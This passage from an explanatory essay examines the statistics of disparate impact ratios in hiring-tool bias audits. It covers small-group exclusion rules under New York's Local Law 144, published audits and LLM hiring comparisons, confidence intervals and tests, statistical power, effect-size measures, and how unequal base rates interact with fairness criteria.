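The 2% cut-off resembles the federal agencies' advice from 1979. It does little to separate reliable ratios from unreliable ones among the 14 combined categories. In an audit of 200 applicants, 2% is 4 people, so a category of 4 must be included. If every category has an underlying selection rate of 30%, there is a 24% chance that none of the four is selected, which makes their ratio 0. There is a 35% chance that two or more are selected. Their rate is then at least 50%, so a category with a rate of 30% has a ratio of 0.6 or less.

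In an audit of 100,000 applicants, the auditor may omit a category of 1,999 people because it is below 2% of the total. At a selection rate of 30%, the typical error in the ratio of a group that size is only about 3.5%. The rule thus lets auditors drop groups whose ratios are precise, even though it keeps others whose ratios are almost meaningless.

Holistic AI, a company that sells these audits, suggests in a blog post that each group should make up at least 5–10% of the sample. This threshold has the same flaw and would exclude more people. A minimum count is better. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, for example, includes a position only if at least 30 applicants reported their race. A minimum number of expected selections would be better still, because among 30 applicants we would expect 9 selections at a selection rate of 30% but fewer than one at 2%.

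### What published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits under the law that they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios involved race or the combined categories, and none came from comparing men with women.

Some of the tools may discriminate by race and not by sex, but chance alone would produce a similar pattern, because sex has two large categories while the other breakdowns have up to 7 and 14, some of them tiny. In 41% of the results with a low ratio, a non-white group had a rate below four-fifths of the white rate. In the other 59%, Gerchick and colleagues found no clear trend in which group had the lowest rate or which served as the benchmark. That inconsistency could come from real bias that varies between tools or from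 sampling error, and the audits don't show which.

According to Gerchick and colleagues, an earlier review, *Null Compliance* (2024), covered 13 audit reports and found that 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8. This seemingly more reassuring result is compatible with the previous one, because if each of 23 ratios independently had a 4% chance of being below 0.8, 61% of audits would contain at least one such ratio. A fifth of the ratios in *Null Compliance* had missing information, mainly for Indigenous groups. Gerchick and colleagues also found that auditors frequently used the 2% option to omit ratios for Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders and for American Indians and Alaska Natives.

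Auditors have not agreed on the benchmark. By the city's definition no ratio can exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits had at least one that did. Most of these resulted from how one auditing firm aggregated data. Another audit appeared to use the highest rate among categories with more than 2% of the data as its benchmark, and a smaller category had a higher rate. That departs from the definition, but it is a sensible way to prevent a few people from determining the benchmark for everyone else.

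Missing demographic data affect small categories most. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much each ratio could change if all the applicants of unknown race or sex belonged to one category. In the city's first example, 250 applicants have an unknown race or sex. If all of them were Native American women, that group's selection rate could be from 7/267 to 257/267, and its ratio from 0.05 to 1.84. Under this assumption, which Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge is extreme, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. If the unknown applicants had the same demographic mix as the known ones, the figure would be 28%.

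Workday's *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight*, a more recent audit, deals with small numbers by limiting which jobs it includes. It covers applications from September 2025 to February 2026, but only for the five job profiles with the most applications, and only for profiles with enough applicants in each group. It reports no evidence of disparate impact. That may be true of those jobs, but the audit leaves out applicants for less popular jobs.

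BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2026), conducted for another vendor, Eightfold, examined an AI interviewer that had too little real data on race. The auditor used language models to play job candidates and indicated their race only through their names. Auditors can create as many of these interviews as they like, which removes the problem of small groups. But the results describe how the tool responds to names, and real candidates from different groups may also differ in accent, work history or the way they answer questions. BABL AI warns that real interviews may differ from the synthetic ones.

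Enforcement has been weak. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote. The New York State Comptroller later reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the city agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and employers should expect stricter enforcement. DCI carries out the bias audits the law requires, so it benefits if employers take the law more seriously. Stricter enforcement would produce more audits, but it wouldn't make a ratio based on 17 people more informative.

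### Lower ratios for combined groups: a test of hiring models

Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, compared nine language models with Match Score, a model built for hiring. All four authors work at Eightfold, which makes Match Score, and the roughly 10,000 pairs of candidates and jobs came from the company's own audit data. Software removed names and other personal details from the résumés. The study counted a candidate as selected if the score reached the model's median, and it divided the smallest group rate by the largest. These are the results for Match Score and five of the nine language models:

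| Model | Gender (2 groups) | Race (7 groups) | Race and gender (14 groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match Score | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| o3-mini | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.62 |

Splitting racial groups by gender tends to lower the ratio whether or not the model treats men and women differently within each group. If everyone reports both race and gender, a racial group's rate is an average of its men's and women's rates, so the lowest of the 14 rates can't be above the lowest of the 7, and the highest of the 14 can't be below the highest of the 7. The combined ratio can therefore only stay the same or drop. It rises slightly for o3-mini, so the two columns must cover different people. GPT-4o's figures also show this, because its rate for Native Americans is 59.3%,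 which is lower than its rates for both Native American women (64.4%) and men (61.2%). Presumably many candidates gave their race but not their gender.

Anzenberg and colleagues don't give group sizes, but their confidence intervals allow a rough estimate. GPT-4o's race ratio compares Native American with Asian candidates and has an interval of ±0.071. Working backwards from that interval through the variance formula for ln R gives around 300 to 400 Native American candidates. With seven groups of 300, all with an underlying rate of 65%, chance would typically give a smallest-over-largest ratio of 0.89. Splitting each group in half would lower it to 0.81. So the number and size of the groups could explain a drop of several hundredths between the last two columns.

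However, chance probably doesn't explain the ratios near 0.6. Match Score rated the same candidates and still reached about 0.9 with 14 groups. If small groups alone could lower a ratio to 0.6, Match Score's ratio would probably have been low too. Most likely, several of the language models had real disparities by race that the combined figures overstate somewhat.

Anzenberg and colleagues go further and argue that the language models' rates vary too much for noise to explain. A large spread doesn't establish that by itself, because small groups produce one too. The study also makes an error in the vendor's favour, stating that Match Score's combined ratio never falls below 0.906 when its table lists 0.897 for Native American men. The difference is trivial, and both figures are well above 0.8. The vendor's commercial interest is a better reason than this error to want the group counts, which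 would let outsiders check the comparison.

The results are also compatible with *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, which found that every model it tested from July 2024 onwards either showed no significant racial gap or favoured Black-coded names. That study changed only the name on each résumé. Anzenberg and colleagues removed the names and compared different people's résumés, so their ratios also reflect differences in experience and education.

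### Whether to leave small groups out

Excluding small groups can prevent a ratio based on a few people from misleading readers about that group and, if its rate is the benchmark, about every other group. Lum and colleagues warn that publishing such a ratio may also prompt a company to alter a model that had no problem, and that adding fairness constraints can make a model less useful for everyone. But they also object to dropping small groups, because this can further marginalise people who are already marginalised. The same groups are small in every audit, so an exclusion rule will probably leave them out year after year.

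One compromise is to weight groups by size. Ferrara and colleagues describe a 2018 proposal by Kearns and colleagues to multiply each group's gap in selection rates by its share of the population. Suppose a group that makes up 1% of 10,000 applicants has a selection rate 30 points lower than everyone else's, and another group that makes up 50% has a rate 1 point lower. The weighted gaps are 0.3 and 0.5 points, so the second counts as worse. This is reasonable as a count of lost opportunities, since the small group loses about 30 selections and the large group about 50. But the process is far more unfair to a member of the small group.

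Gohar and Cheng, whom Ferrara and colleagues quote, object that the weighting "may not adequately protect small subgroups" even when they face severe unfairness. The weighting also does not help distinguish real disparities from random error. Multiplying a gap by 0.01 shrinks both by the same factor, so it reduces false alarms from small groups only by reducing true alarms as well.

The conflict gets worse as auditors consider more attributes. Two sexes, seven racial categories and five age bands make 70 groups. In an audit of 10,000 people, these would average 143 people each, but real groups vary much more in size. In the census data that Lum and colleagues used, many combinations of race and ten-year age band contained a single person. Himmelreich and colleagues (2025) call this the intersectionality problem and treat it as both statistical and moral. Fairness to women over 50 from a small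 ethnic group matters as much as fairness to anyone else, but auditors may be unable to tell from the data whether these women receive it, because below a certain group size no test could detect even the worst treatment.

An auditor can leave a small group out of the ratios and not use it as the benchmark, but still publish its counts and state that the data are too few for a conclusion. Holistic AI suggests marking such results with an asterisk, and New York's rule already requires the counts and rates.

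### Pooling over time, sites and groups

The remaining option is to merge small groups into a larger "Other" category. Holistic AI mentions this option but notes that it can make bias against one of the merged groups harder to find. For example, if a tool selects 12 of 20 people from one group and 4 of 20 from another, the merged selection rate is 40%. If the reference group's rate is also 40%, the merged group's ratio is 1, which hides the second group's ratio of 0.5.

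Pooling data over time keeps the groups separate but assumes the selection process stayed the same. Suppose a vendor updates its model in October, and a group's selection rate falls from 30% to 15% while the reference rate stays at 30%. With equal numbers of applicants each month, the group's rate for the year is 26% and its ratio is 0.88, although the ratio has been 0.5 since October.

Pooling data across employers has the same weakness. New York's rule lets an auditor combine data from several employers that use a tool. An employer that has already used the tool can rely on such an audit if it contributed its own data, but the rule sets no minimum. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of an employer's own data its audit contained. They also found apparently identical results in audits posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, all for tools from the vendor HireVue.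 A job seeker reading one of these audits may learn how the tool performs on average but almost nothing about the employer.

Pooling the pymetrics data hides adverse impact in individual positions. Across all 4.2 million applications, the software recommended 52.5% of Black and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier reported pooled results of this kind and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny under US standards. But even after the correction for multiple tests, about one position in nine had adverse impact against Black applicants, and 26% of the applications from Black applicants went to such positions.

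## Confidence intervals and tests for the ratio

Raghavan and Kim describe two imaginary firms that each hire 30% of men and 20% of women. One has 100 applicants of each sex and the other has 10. Both have a disparate impact ratio of 0.67, but a confidence interval shows how much less precise the smaller firm's estimate is.

The usual interval uses the variance formula for the logarithm of the ratio, derived earlier, with the measured rates in place of the unknown underlying ones. Each group contributes the share it had rejected divided by the number it had hired. For the firm with 100 applicants of each sex:

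1. The natural logarithm of 0.667 is −0.405.
2. The variance is 0.8/20 + 0.7/30 = 0.063.
3. The standard error is the square root of that, 0.252.
4. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives −0.899 to 0.088.
5. Raising e to those powers turns them back into ratios, 0.41 to 1.09.

The smaller firm hired only 2 women and 3 men. The variance is 0.8/2 + 0.7/3 = 0.633, the standard error is 0.796, and the interval for the ratio is 0.14 to 3.2. These figures are compatible with women having anywhere from about a seventh to about three times men's chance of being hired.

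Even the larger firm's interval includes 1, so 200 applicants and 50 hires are too few to rule out equal underlying rates. With the same percentages, the interval would exclude 1 only if there were at least about 150 applicants of each sex.

### Choosing an interval or a test

There are several other ways to analyse the same hires, and they don't always agree.

| Method | 100 of each sex | 10 of each sex |
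|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio interval | 0.41 to 1.09 | 0.14 to 3.2 |
| Direct-ratio interval | 0.34 to 0.996 | −0.37 to 1.71 |
| Bayesian interval, flat prior | 0.41 to 1.08 | 0.16 to 2.8 |
| Interval for the difference, women minus men | −21.9 to 1.9 points | −47.7 to 27.7 points |
| Z-test of the difference, p-value | 10% | 61% |
| Fisher's exact test, p-value | 14% | 100% |

The direct-ratio interval is calculated without logarithms, so it extends the same distance above and below 0.67. For the smaller firm, its lower end is negative, which is impossible for this ratio. For the larger firm, it just excludes 1, so an analyst who used it would report a significant disparity, while one who used any other method in the table would not. When results are this close, analysts can avoid choosing a method for its result only by choosing it before they see the data.

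*Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases* recommends the log-ratio interval for samples of about 50 or fewer, where the direct interval behaves erratically, and the direct interval for larger samples. It prefers the direct interval there because the law favours the more cautious of two methods. But housing cases use the ratio of rejection rates, where a disparity is a value above 1 and the test is whether the lower end of the interval is above 1. Both ends of the direct interval are always lower than those of the log-ratio interval, so the direct interval is less likely to show a rejection ratio above 1 and more likely to show a selection ratio below 1. The log-ratio interval is therefore the more cautious choice for the disparate impact ratio at any sample size.

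The choice between the log-ratio interval and the interval for the difference rarely matters except in small samples. In 1,500 comparisons of household incomes across the 50 states, the same paper found 21 in which the two led to opposite conclusions. The sample sizes in those cases ranged from 10 to 52.

A test of whether the difference in rates is 0 also tests whether the ratio is 1, because the two null hypotheses are the same. The z-test divides the difference by the standard error it would have if both groups shared the overall rate. For the larger firm, that is 0.10/0.061, or 1.63, which is below the 1.96 required for significance at the 5% level.

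Checking whether the groups' separate confidence intervals overlap is a poor substitute for an interval that compares their rates directly. Suppose a landlord's policy excludes 60% of 200 families in one group and 48% of 257 in another. The first group's 95% interval starts at 53.2% and the second's ends at 54.1%, so they overlap. But the 95% interval for the difference starts at 2.9 percentage points, which is enough to reject equal rates.

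Fisher's exact test treats the total number of hires as fixed and adds up the probabilities of all splits at least as unlikely as the observed one. The smaller firm's five hires were split 2 and 3, as evenly as possible, so every possible split counts and the p-value is 100%. Many analysts use the test for small samples because it avoids the bell-curve approximation. But it gives fewer false alarms than its nominal level allows. With 10 people in each group and a 30% hiring rate in both, Fisher's test at the 5% level gives a false alarm about 1.2% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the z-test.

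This strictness makes real disparities harder to detect. Collins and Morris (2008), in *Testing for adverse impact when sample size is small*, compared several tests and advised against Fisher's for this reason. They found that the ordinary z-test performed reasonably well except in extremely small samples. Biddle and Morris (2011), in *Using Lancaster's Mid-P Correction to the Fisher's Exact Test for Adverse Impact*, examined a less strict version of Fisher's test that counts only half the probability of results exactly as lopsided as the observed one. For the larger firm, this lowers the p-value from 14% to about 11%, close to the z-test's.

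A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, which is an assumption about how plausible each possible rate was before the data came in. A flat prior treats all rates as equally plausible, which has the same effect as adding one hired and one rejected applicant to each group. Given the prior, the underlying ratio has a 95% probability of lying inside the interval, which is how people often misread an ordinary confidence interval. The drawback is that someone has to choose the prior. The choice hardly matters with 100 people in each group, but with 10 it changes the upper end of the interval from 3.2 to 2.8.

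### Most tests on small groups will miss a real disparity

Suppose the larger firm's underlying rates are 30% and 20%. A z-test on 100 applicants of each sex would detect the disparity about 37% of the time. For 80% power, the firm would need about 290 applicants of each sex. At the smaller firm, the z-test would be significant about 6% of the time, sometimes in the wrong direction, and Fisher's test about 2% of the time.

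Specialists in hiring tests have known for decades that significance tests for disparate impact can have low power in small samples. According to *Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases*, Morris and Lobsenz found in 2000 that both the test of the difference and the test based on the log-ratio had low power at the 5% level. They suggested a looser significance level or a one-sided test, but mainly proposed reporting the ratio with a confidence interval. Collins and Morris concluded that significance testing had limited value in small samples because every test they tried had low power.

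A one-sided test looks only for a disadvantage to women, and would raise the larger firm's power from 37% to about 50%. It would also double the risk of wrongly finding such a disadvantage, from 2.5% to 5%. Which error is worse depends on whom it harms, since a false alarm harms the employer or landlord and a missed disparity harms the disadvantaged group. The fair housing paper argues that the customary 5% level implies a weighting of these harms that probably doesn't match how serious they are.

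A non-significant result is therefore not evidence of fairness. In *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, Cascio and Aguinis (2001) say that treating it as such misuses significance tests. They also warn against assuming that a result significant at the 1% level shows a larger disparity than one significant at the 5% level.

The misreading is especially harmful when a company tests its own model. Raghavan and Kim describe developers who compare selection rates across groups, remove the inputs that contribute to any significant difference, rebuild the model and repeat until it passes. If passing means finding "no significant difference", the easiest way for a company to pass is to test the model on fewer people.

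### A test that adapts to group size

Machine learning researchers later took up the same problem. In 2018, Besse and colleagues worked out how ratios of fairness measures behave in large samples, which gives confidence intervals for the disparate impact ratio. Ferrara and colleagues extended this to any measure that is a smooth function of the shares of people in the cells of an outcome table. The variance of such a measure depends on how much the shares vary together and how sensitive the measure is to each. For the disparate impact ratio, this gives the variance formula used above.

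Large-sample formulas fail for the smallest groups, so Ferrara and colleagues combine two tests. They compare each group with everyone outside it, using the difference in selection rates. Each comparison uses four counts, the numbers of people selected and rejected inside and outside the group.

If all four counts are at least 30, the procedure uses a Wald test, a large-sample test that divides the measured difference by its estimated standard error. If any count is below 30, it uses a Bayesian test with a flat prior. A computer draws many sets of rates that are plausible given the data, calculates the difference for each set, and takes the middle 95% of those differences as the interval. In either case, the result counts as a violation if the interval excludes zero.

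Their results for the Adult data, the US census records that fairness researchers often use, show why the switch is necessary. The model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000, and the intervals are in percentage points:

| Group | People | Large-sample interval | Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls under 18, race "Other" | 2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −19.0 to 48.8 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −27.1 to 4.1 | −17.6 to 17.6 |
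| White women over 65 | 210 | −18.2 to −12.3 | −17.4 to −11.5 |
| Black people | 1,522 | −13.0 to −9.7 | −12.7 to −9.7 |

The model did not predict a high income for either of the two girls. Their measured rate is therefore 0, and the usual formula p(1 − p)/n gives a variance of 0, even though two people are too few to establish the rate. The interval's small remaining width comes from uncertainty about everyone else's rate. A bootstrap gives the same overly narrow interval, because every sample redrawn from two rejections contains only rejections. The log-ratio interval is undefined because zero has no logarithm. The methods nearly agree for the two larger groups.

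The cut-off of 30 is a common rule of thumb, and the results don't depend much on it. The procedure found 1,159 violations across all the groups and repetitions in the Adult data with a cut-off of 1, 1,118 with a cut-off of 5, and about 1,097 with cut-offs of 20 or more.

For the main experiment, Ferrara and colleagues used Adult and the COMPAS data on criminal defendants. They split each data set at random 20 times, trained a model on two thirds of the people and tested it on the rest. Each time they examined groups defined by race, age, sex and every combination of these. They compared their procedure with a fixed rule that reports a violation whenever the gap exceeds 10 points.

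In COMPAS, the fixed rule flagged one small group in about half the splits, while the new procedure never found enough evidence to flag it. In Adult, one large group had a gap below 10 points, which the new procedure flagged and the fixed rule did not. The new procedure wasn't always stable. For one Adult group, each method's answer changed from split to split.

This consistency is weaker evidence than it looks, because a test with almost no power will give the same answer in every split whether or not the model treats the group fairly. Nobody knows the underlying disparities in these data sets, so the experiment can't show which answers were right. The published procedure also tests each group at the same significance level, so false alarms still accumulate when an auditor examines many groups. Its main benefit is that it keeps auditors from drawing confident conclusions from groups of two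 or twelve people.

### When even the worst outcome proves nothing

Some groups are so small that no result, or only an extreme one, would count as evidence. Ferrara and colleagues calculate these limits for different overall rejection rates, and it is easy to convert them into disparate impact ratios:

| Share of everyone rejected | People in the group | Rejections needed for a significant result | Resulting ratio |
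|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 | 6 | 0.57 |
| 40% | 10 | 8 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 10 | 9 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 35 | 35 | 0 |

When half of all applicants are rejected, a group of 10 must have at least 9 rejections to produce a significant result. With 8 rejections, the group's ratio is 0.4, half the four-fifths threshold, but the result is still not significant. When 90% of applicants are rejected, a group needs at least 35 members to produce a significant result, and a group of exactly 35 does so only if all of them are rejected. Ferrara calls the range below such a minimum a "no-power zone".

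A group that reaches the minimum size can still be too small for the test to detect a disparity reliably. Suppose the overall selection rate is 10% and a group of 35 has an underlying rate of 5%, half of everyone else's. The test detects the disparity only if none of the 35 is selected. The chance of that is 0.95 to the 35th power, or 17%, so the test would miss the disparity about five times in six.

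The exact limits depend on the test. If 30% of everyone is rejected, a group of 10 that is treated equally will still have six or more rejections 4.7% of the time. That is nearly twice the 2.5% that a two-sided test at the 5% level normally allows in each direction, so a stricter test would require seven rejections.

### Different from 1, below 0.8 or above 0.8

People use the ratio to support three claims, which they can check with a confidence interval. The data support the claim that the groups' underlying rates differ if the whole interval is on one side of 1. They support the claim that the underlying ratio is below 0.8 if the whole interval is below 0.8, and the claim that it is above 0.8 if the whole interval is above 0.8.

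Firms of different sizes with the same hiring rates of 30% and 20% show how much more data the second claim takes than the first:

| Applicants of each sex | 95% interval for the ratio | Shown to differ from 1? | Shown to be below 0.8? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.14 to 3.2 | No | No |
| 100 | 0.41 to 1.09 | No | No |
| 300 | 0.50 to 0.89 | Yes | No |
| 1,000 | 0.57 to 0.78 | Yes | Yes |

Analysts often conclude that there is adverse impact when the difference is statistically significant and the measured ratio is below 0.8, as *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* does. This is a sensible screen, but it doesn't show that the underlying ratio is below 0.8. The firm with 300 applicants of each sex meets both conditions, although an underlying ratio of 0.85 is compatible with its data.

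*Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases* gives the example of a landlord who excludes 60% of one group and 48% of the other. The rejection ratio is 1.25, exactly the housing benchmark, and the difference is statistically significant. But the lower end of the confidence interval for the ratio is 1.04, so the data establish that the ratio is above 1 but not that it reaches 1.25.

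A company that says its process passes the four-fifths rule is making the third claim. Suppose two employers each hire 30% of men and 29% of women, a ratio of 0.97. Neither difference is significant. The first employer has 1,000 applicants of each sex, and its interval is 0.84 to 1.11, which supports the claim because the whole interval is above 0.8. The second has 100 of each, and its interval is 0.63 to 1.48, so its true ratio could be below 0.8. Medical researchers use the same reasoning in non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is at most slightly worse than an old one.

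The group size this takes is easy to calculate when the reference group is very large and the two selection rates are equal. If the measured ratio is exactly 1, the lower end of the interval is above 0.8 when 1.96 standard errors are less than ln(1/0.8), or 0.223. With selection rate p, the smaller group then needs about

n = 77.2 × (1 − p)/p

people. But chance will put the measured ratio below 1 about half the time, so a group of this size has only about an even chance of clearing the line. An 80% chance takes roughly twice as many people.

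| Selection rate in both groups | People needed if the measured ratio is exactly 1 | People needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80 | 160 |
| 30% | 180 | 370 |
| 10% | 690 | 1,420 |
| 5% | 1,470 | 3,000 |
| 2% | 3,780 | 7,720 |

If the reference group is no larger than the other, each needs twice as many people. The required sizes also rise quickly as the measured ratio falls below 1. With a reference rate of 30% and a measured ratio of 0.9, the smaller group needs about 750 people. Many published ratios above 0.8 come from far smaller groups. These ratios may be accurate, but the data can't rule out a true ratio below 0.8.

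### Large employers and trivial gaps

Employers have the opposite complaint about significance tests, that with enough applicants, almost any difference becomes significant. Jacobs, Murphy and Silva made this argument in a 2013 article subtitled "Being Big is Worse than Being Bad". Raghavan and Kim cite it for the point that large data sets reveal small, idiosyncratic biases that may not justify legal action.

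Suppose an employer with 100,000 applicants of each sex hires 30% of men and 29.5% of women. The ratio is 0.98, but the p-value is about 1.4%. The firm with 100 applicants of each sex had a ratio of 0.67 and a p-value of 10%. A court that looked only at significance would act only against the larger employer, even though its disparity is much smaller.

In *Using effect size measures to reform the determination of adverse impact*, Murphy and Jacobs (2012) propose that a difference between groups should count as adverse impact only if it exceeds a minimum size, even when it is statistically significant. Their measures of size include the standardised difference, d, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, and the percentage of the variation in outcomes that group membership explains. They expect a minimum to spare employers frivolous claims and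 let agencies concentrate on practices that discriminate.

The standardised difference doesn't change when an employer moves the cut-off score, which is both an advantage over the ratio and a weakness. Researchers conventionally call a d of 0.2 small, and with two equal groups, group membership then explains only about 1% of the variation in scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 gives a ratio of 0.84 when an employer takes about half of the reference group, but 0.61 when it takes only the top 2.3%. A difference that looks negligible across all applicants can therefore make a group's selection rate more than a third lower than the reference group's when the cut-off is high. Half a percentage point can also matter, since it amounts to 500 jobs for the employer with 100,000 female applicants.

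Ivrissimtzis and colleagues proposed another way to measure size in January 2026. They take the measured rates as given and calculate how many people a test would need to detect the gap between them. The fewer it needs, the greater the bias. For rates p₁ and p₂, the number in each group is

N = ½ × ((z₁ + z₂) / (arcsin √p₁ − arcsin √p₂))²

where z₁ and z₂ depend on the chosen significance level and power. Changing either multiplies every N by the same factor, so it can't alter which of two systems ranks as more biased.

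The measure was designed for error rates, but the formula also works for selection rates. With the original settings, a gap between 20% and 30% gives an N of about 320. Both of Raghavan and Kim's firms get this score because the formula doesn't use the number of applicants a firm had. Although N comes from significance testing, it measures the size of the disparity, so an analyst still needs an interval to show how reliable the rates are.

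This measure can give the opposite result from the four-fifths rule. In the earlier comparison, the employer that hires 2% of white and 1.5% of Black applicants fails the rule and has an N of about 11,700. The employer that hires 90% and 73% passes, but its N is about 85, so by this measure it is much more biased. The measure also depends on more than the percentage-point gap. A five-point gap takes about 110 people per group to detect when the rates are 0.1% and 5.1%, but about 1,700 when they are 50% and 55%.

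In Ivrissimtzis and colleagues' comparison of face recognition systems, the new measure, N, sometimes ranks systems in the same order as the difference in recognition rates and sometimes doesn't. On white faces, one system recognised 95.8% of women and 98.8% of men, and another recognised 92.7% and 95.8%. The first system has a very slightly smaller gap, but it counts as more biased because its N is lower, at 462 against 946. Its error rate for women is 3.5 times its rate for men, compared with 1.7 times for the second system.

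Tobia explains in *Disparate Statistics* that federal appeals courts disagree about whether a small disparity can support a claim. Under guidelines issued in 2020, the Labor Department's contractor office first required statistical significance and then considered the disparity's size. A ratio above 0.8 made action unlikely, a ratio of 0.7 to 0.8 made it likely, and a lower ratio made it very likely. The office could also consider the difference in selection rates, a measure meant for selective jobs. A gap of 2 percentage points or less made action unlikely, and a gap above 5 points made it very likely. If an employer hires 5% of one group and 3.5% of another, the ratio is 0.7, but the gap is only 1.5 points.

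Both complaints about significance tests arise because a p-value combines the size of a disparity with the amount of data. Reporting the selection rates, the ratio and its interval separates the two. For the employer with 100,000 applicants of each sex, the interval is 0.970 to 0.997, so the disparity is probably real, but the ratio is well above the four-fifths line. For the firm with 10 of each, the interval is 0.14 to 3.2, which is compatible with severe discrimination against either women or men.

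## Reading the ratio beside other fairness measures

Suppose an employer tests a résumé-screening model on past applicants before using it. A panel has already judged from each full application whether the person was qualified. Group A has 1,000 applicants, 350 of them qualified. The model selects 300 people from Group A, including 245 who are qualified. Group B has 40 applicants, 10 of them qualified. The model selects 8 people from Group B, including 6 who are qualified.

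Group A's selection rate is 30% and group B's is 20%, so the disparate impact ratio is 0.67 with A as the reference group. The log-ratio interval runs from 0.36 to 1.25, which includes both a severe disadvantage and a modest advantage for B. The p-value is about 17%. The federal agencies' swap test gives no reason to dismiss the result, though, because A still has the higher rate after one selection is moved from A to B, at 29.9% against 22.5%.

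### From a ratio to a number of people

The statistical parity difference is 10 percentage points, with an interval from 23 points in A's favour to 3 points in B's. Multiplying the difference by the size of group B gives the shortfall, the number of extra selections the group would have had at the reference group's rate:

shortfall = group size × reference group's selection rate − group's selections

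At a 30% selection rate, 12 people from group B would have been selected. Only 8 were, so the shortfall is 4 people. That figure describes only these 40 applicants. For another 40 people like them, the interval for the difference implies anything from about 9 selections too few to 1 too many. If the employer has only 308 interview places, the overall selection rate of 29.6% is the better comparison, and the shortfall is 3.8.

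Unlike the ratio, the shortfall depends on group size. If group B had 4,000 members and the same selection rate, the ratio would still be 0.67, but the shortfall would be 400. Like the size-weighted gaps described earlier, the shortfall measures the scale of a loss and is a poor guide to how unfairly a process treats each person.

A related figure is the number of extra selections that would lift the ratio to at least 0.8. Group B needs a selection rate of 24%, or 9.6 people, which rounds up to 10 selections, 2 more than it had. One more selection would give a ratio of 0.75, and two more would give 0.83. For a result that passes, the equivalent figure is the number of lost selections that would make it fail. If group B had started with 10 selections, that number would be one. These counts measure how fragile a result is, but adding two selections is a bad target, because at 10 selections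 group B would still be 2 short of an equal selection rate.

### Adding the true outcomes

None of these figures depends on whether the model chose the right people. That can be checked against the panel's judgements. The last column gives exact 95% intervals for group B.

| Measure | Group A | Group B | Interval for group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 300/1,000 = 30% | 8/40 = 20% | 9% to 36% |
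| Base rate | 350/1,000 = 35% | 10/40 = 25% | 13% to 41% |
| True positive rate | 245/350 = 70% | 6/10 = 60% | 26% to 88% |
| False positive rate | 55/650 = 8% | 2/30 = 7% | 1% to 22% |
| Precision | 245/300 = 82% | 6/8 = 75% | 35% to 97% |
| Accuracy | 840/1,000 = 84% | 34/40 = 85% | 70% to 94% |

The true positive rate matters most to a qualified applicant, and it is 10 points lower for group B. The model selected 6 of group B's 10 qualified applicants, and at group A's rate it would have selected 7. The false positive rate is the share of unqualified applicants who are selected, and it is slightly lower for group B. Precision matters to the recruiter who interviews the people selected. It is also lower for group B, so someone who looked only at precision might conclude that the model is too generous to that group.

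Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is about the same for both groups, but this is weak evidence that the model is fair. The panel judged 30 of the 40 people in group B unqualified, so a model that rejected all 40 would still be 75% accurate for that group.

Every interval for group B contains group A's figure. The table can help identify which measures to investigate further, but it doesn't establish a difference between the groups on any of the six.

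### How unequal base rates lower the ratio

A selection rate combines the base rate with the two error measures. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, start from this identity:

selection rate = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

For group A, that is 0.35 × 0.70 + 0.65 × 0.085, or 30%. Now suppose the model selected members of group B at the same rates, 70% of the qualified and 8.5% of the unqualified. Group B's selection rate would be 23.8%, because fewer of its members are qualified, and the ratio would be 0.795. The model would narrowly fail the four-fifths rule even though its error rates were identical in both groups.

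The same calculation splits group B's shortfall of 4 selections into two parts. With A's error rates, group B would have had about 9.5 selections, so the lower base rate accounts for the drop from 12 to 9.5, and the difference in error rates accounts for the drop from 9.5 to 8. About 2.5 of the 4 missing selections therefore reflect the panel's view that group B contains fewer qualified people, which is based on only 40 people. If group B's underlying base rate were 35%, like A's, a sample of 40 would contain 10 or fewer qualified people about 12% of the time.

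A more accurate model wouldn't improve the ratio. A perfect model selects exactly the qualified people, so the selection rates equal the base rates, and the ratio is 25/35, or 0.71.

This is the conflict between equal selection rates and equalised odds. If both groups have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate, subtracting one group's identity from the other's gives

difference in selection rates = difference in base rates × (true positive rate − false positive rate)

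The left side can be zero only if one of the factors on the right is zero. Either the base rates are equal, or the model selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, which makes it no better than chance at identifying qualified people.

Bargh and colleagues, who work at the Dutch justice ministry, illustrate this with an invented bank that preselects mortgage applications for closer study. Of 6,000 experienced workers, a third would repay on time, compared with a tenth of 2,000 young workers. Their counts give three versions of the model:

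| | Would repay, preselected (both groups) | Would not repay, preselected: experienced | Would not repay, preselected: young | Selection rate: experienced | Selection rate: young |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No better than chance | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Equal error rates | 70% | 30% | 30% | 43% | 34% |
| Equal selection rates | 70% | 10% | 26% | 30% | 30% |

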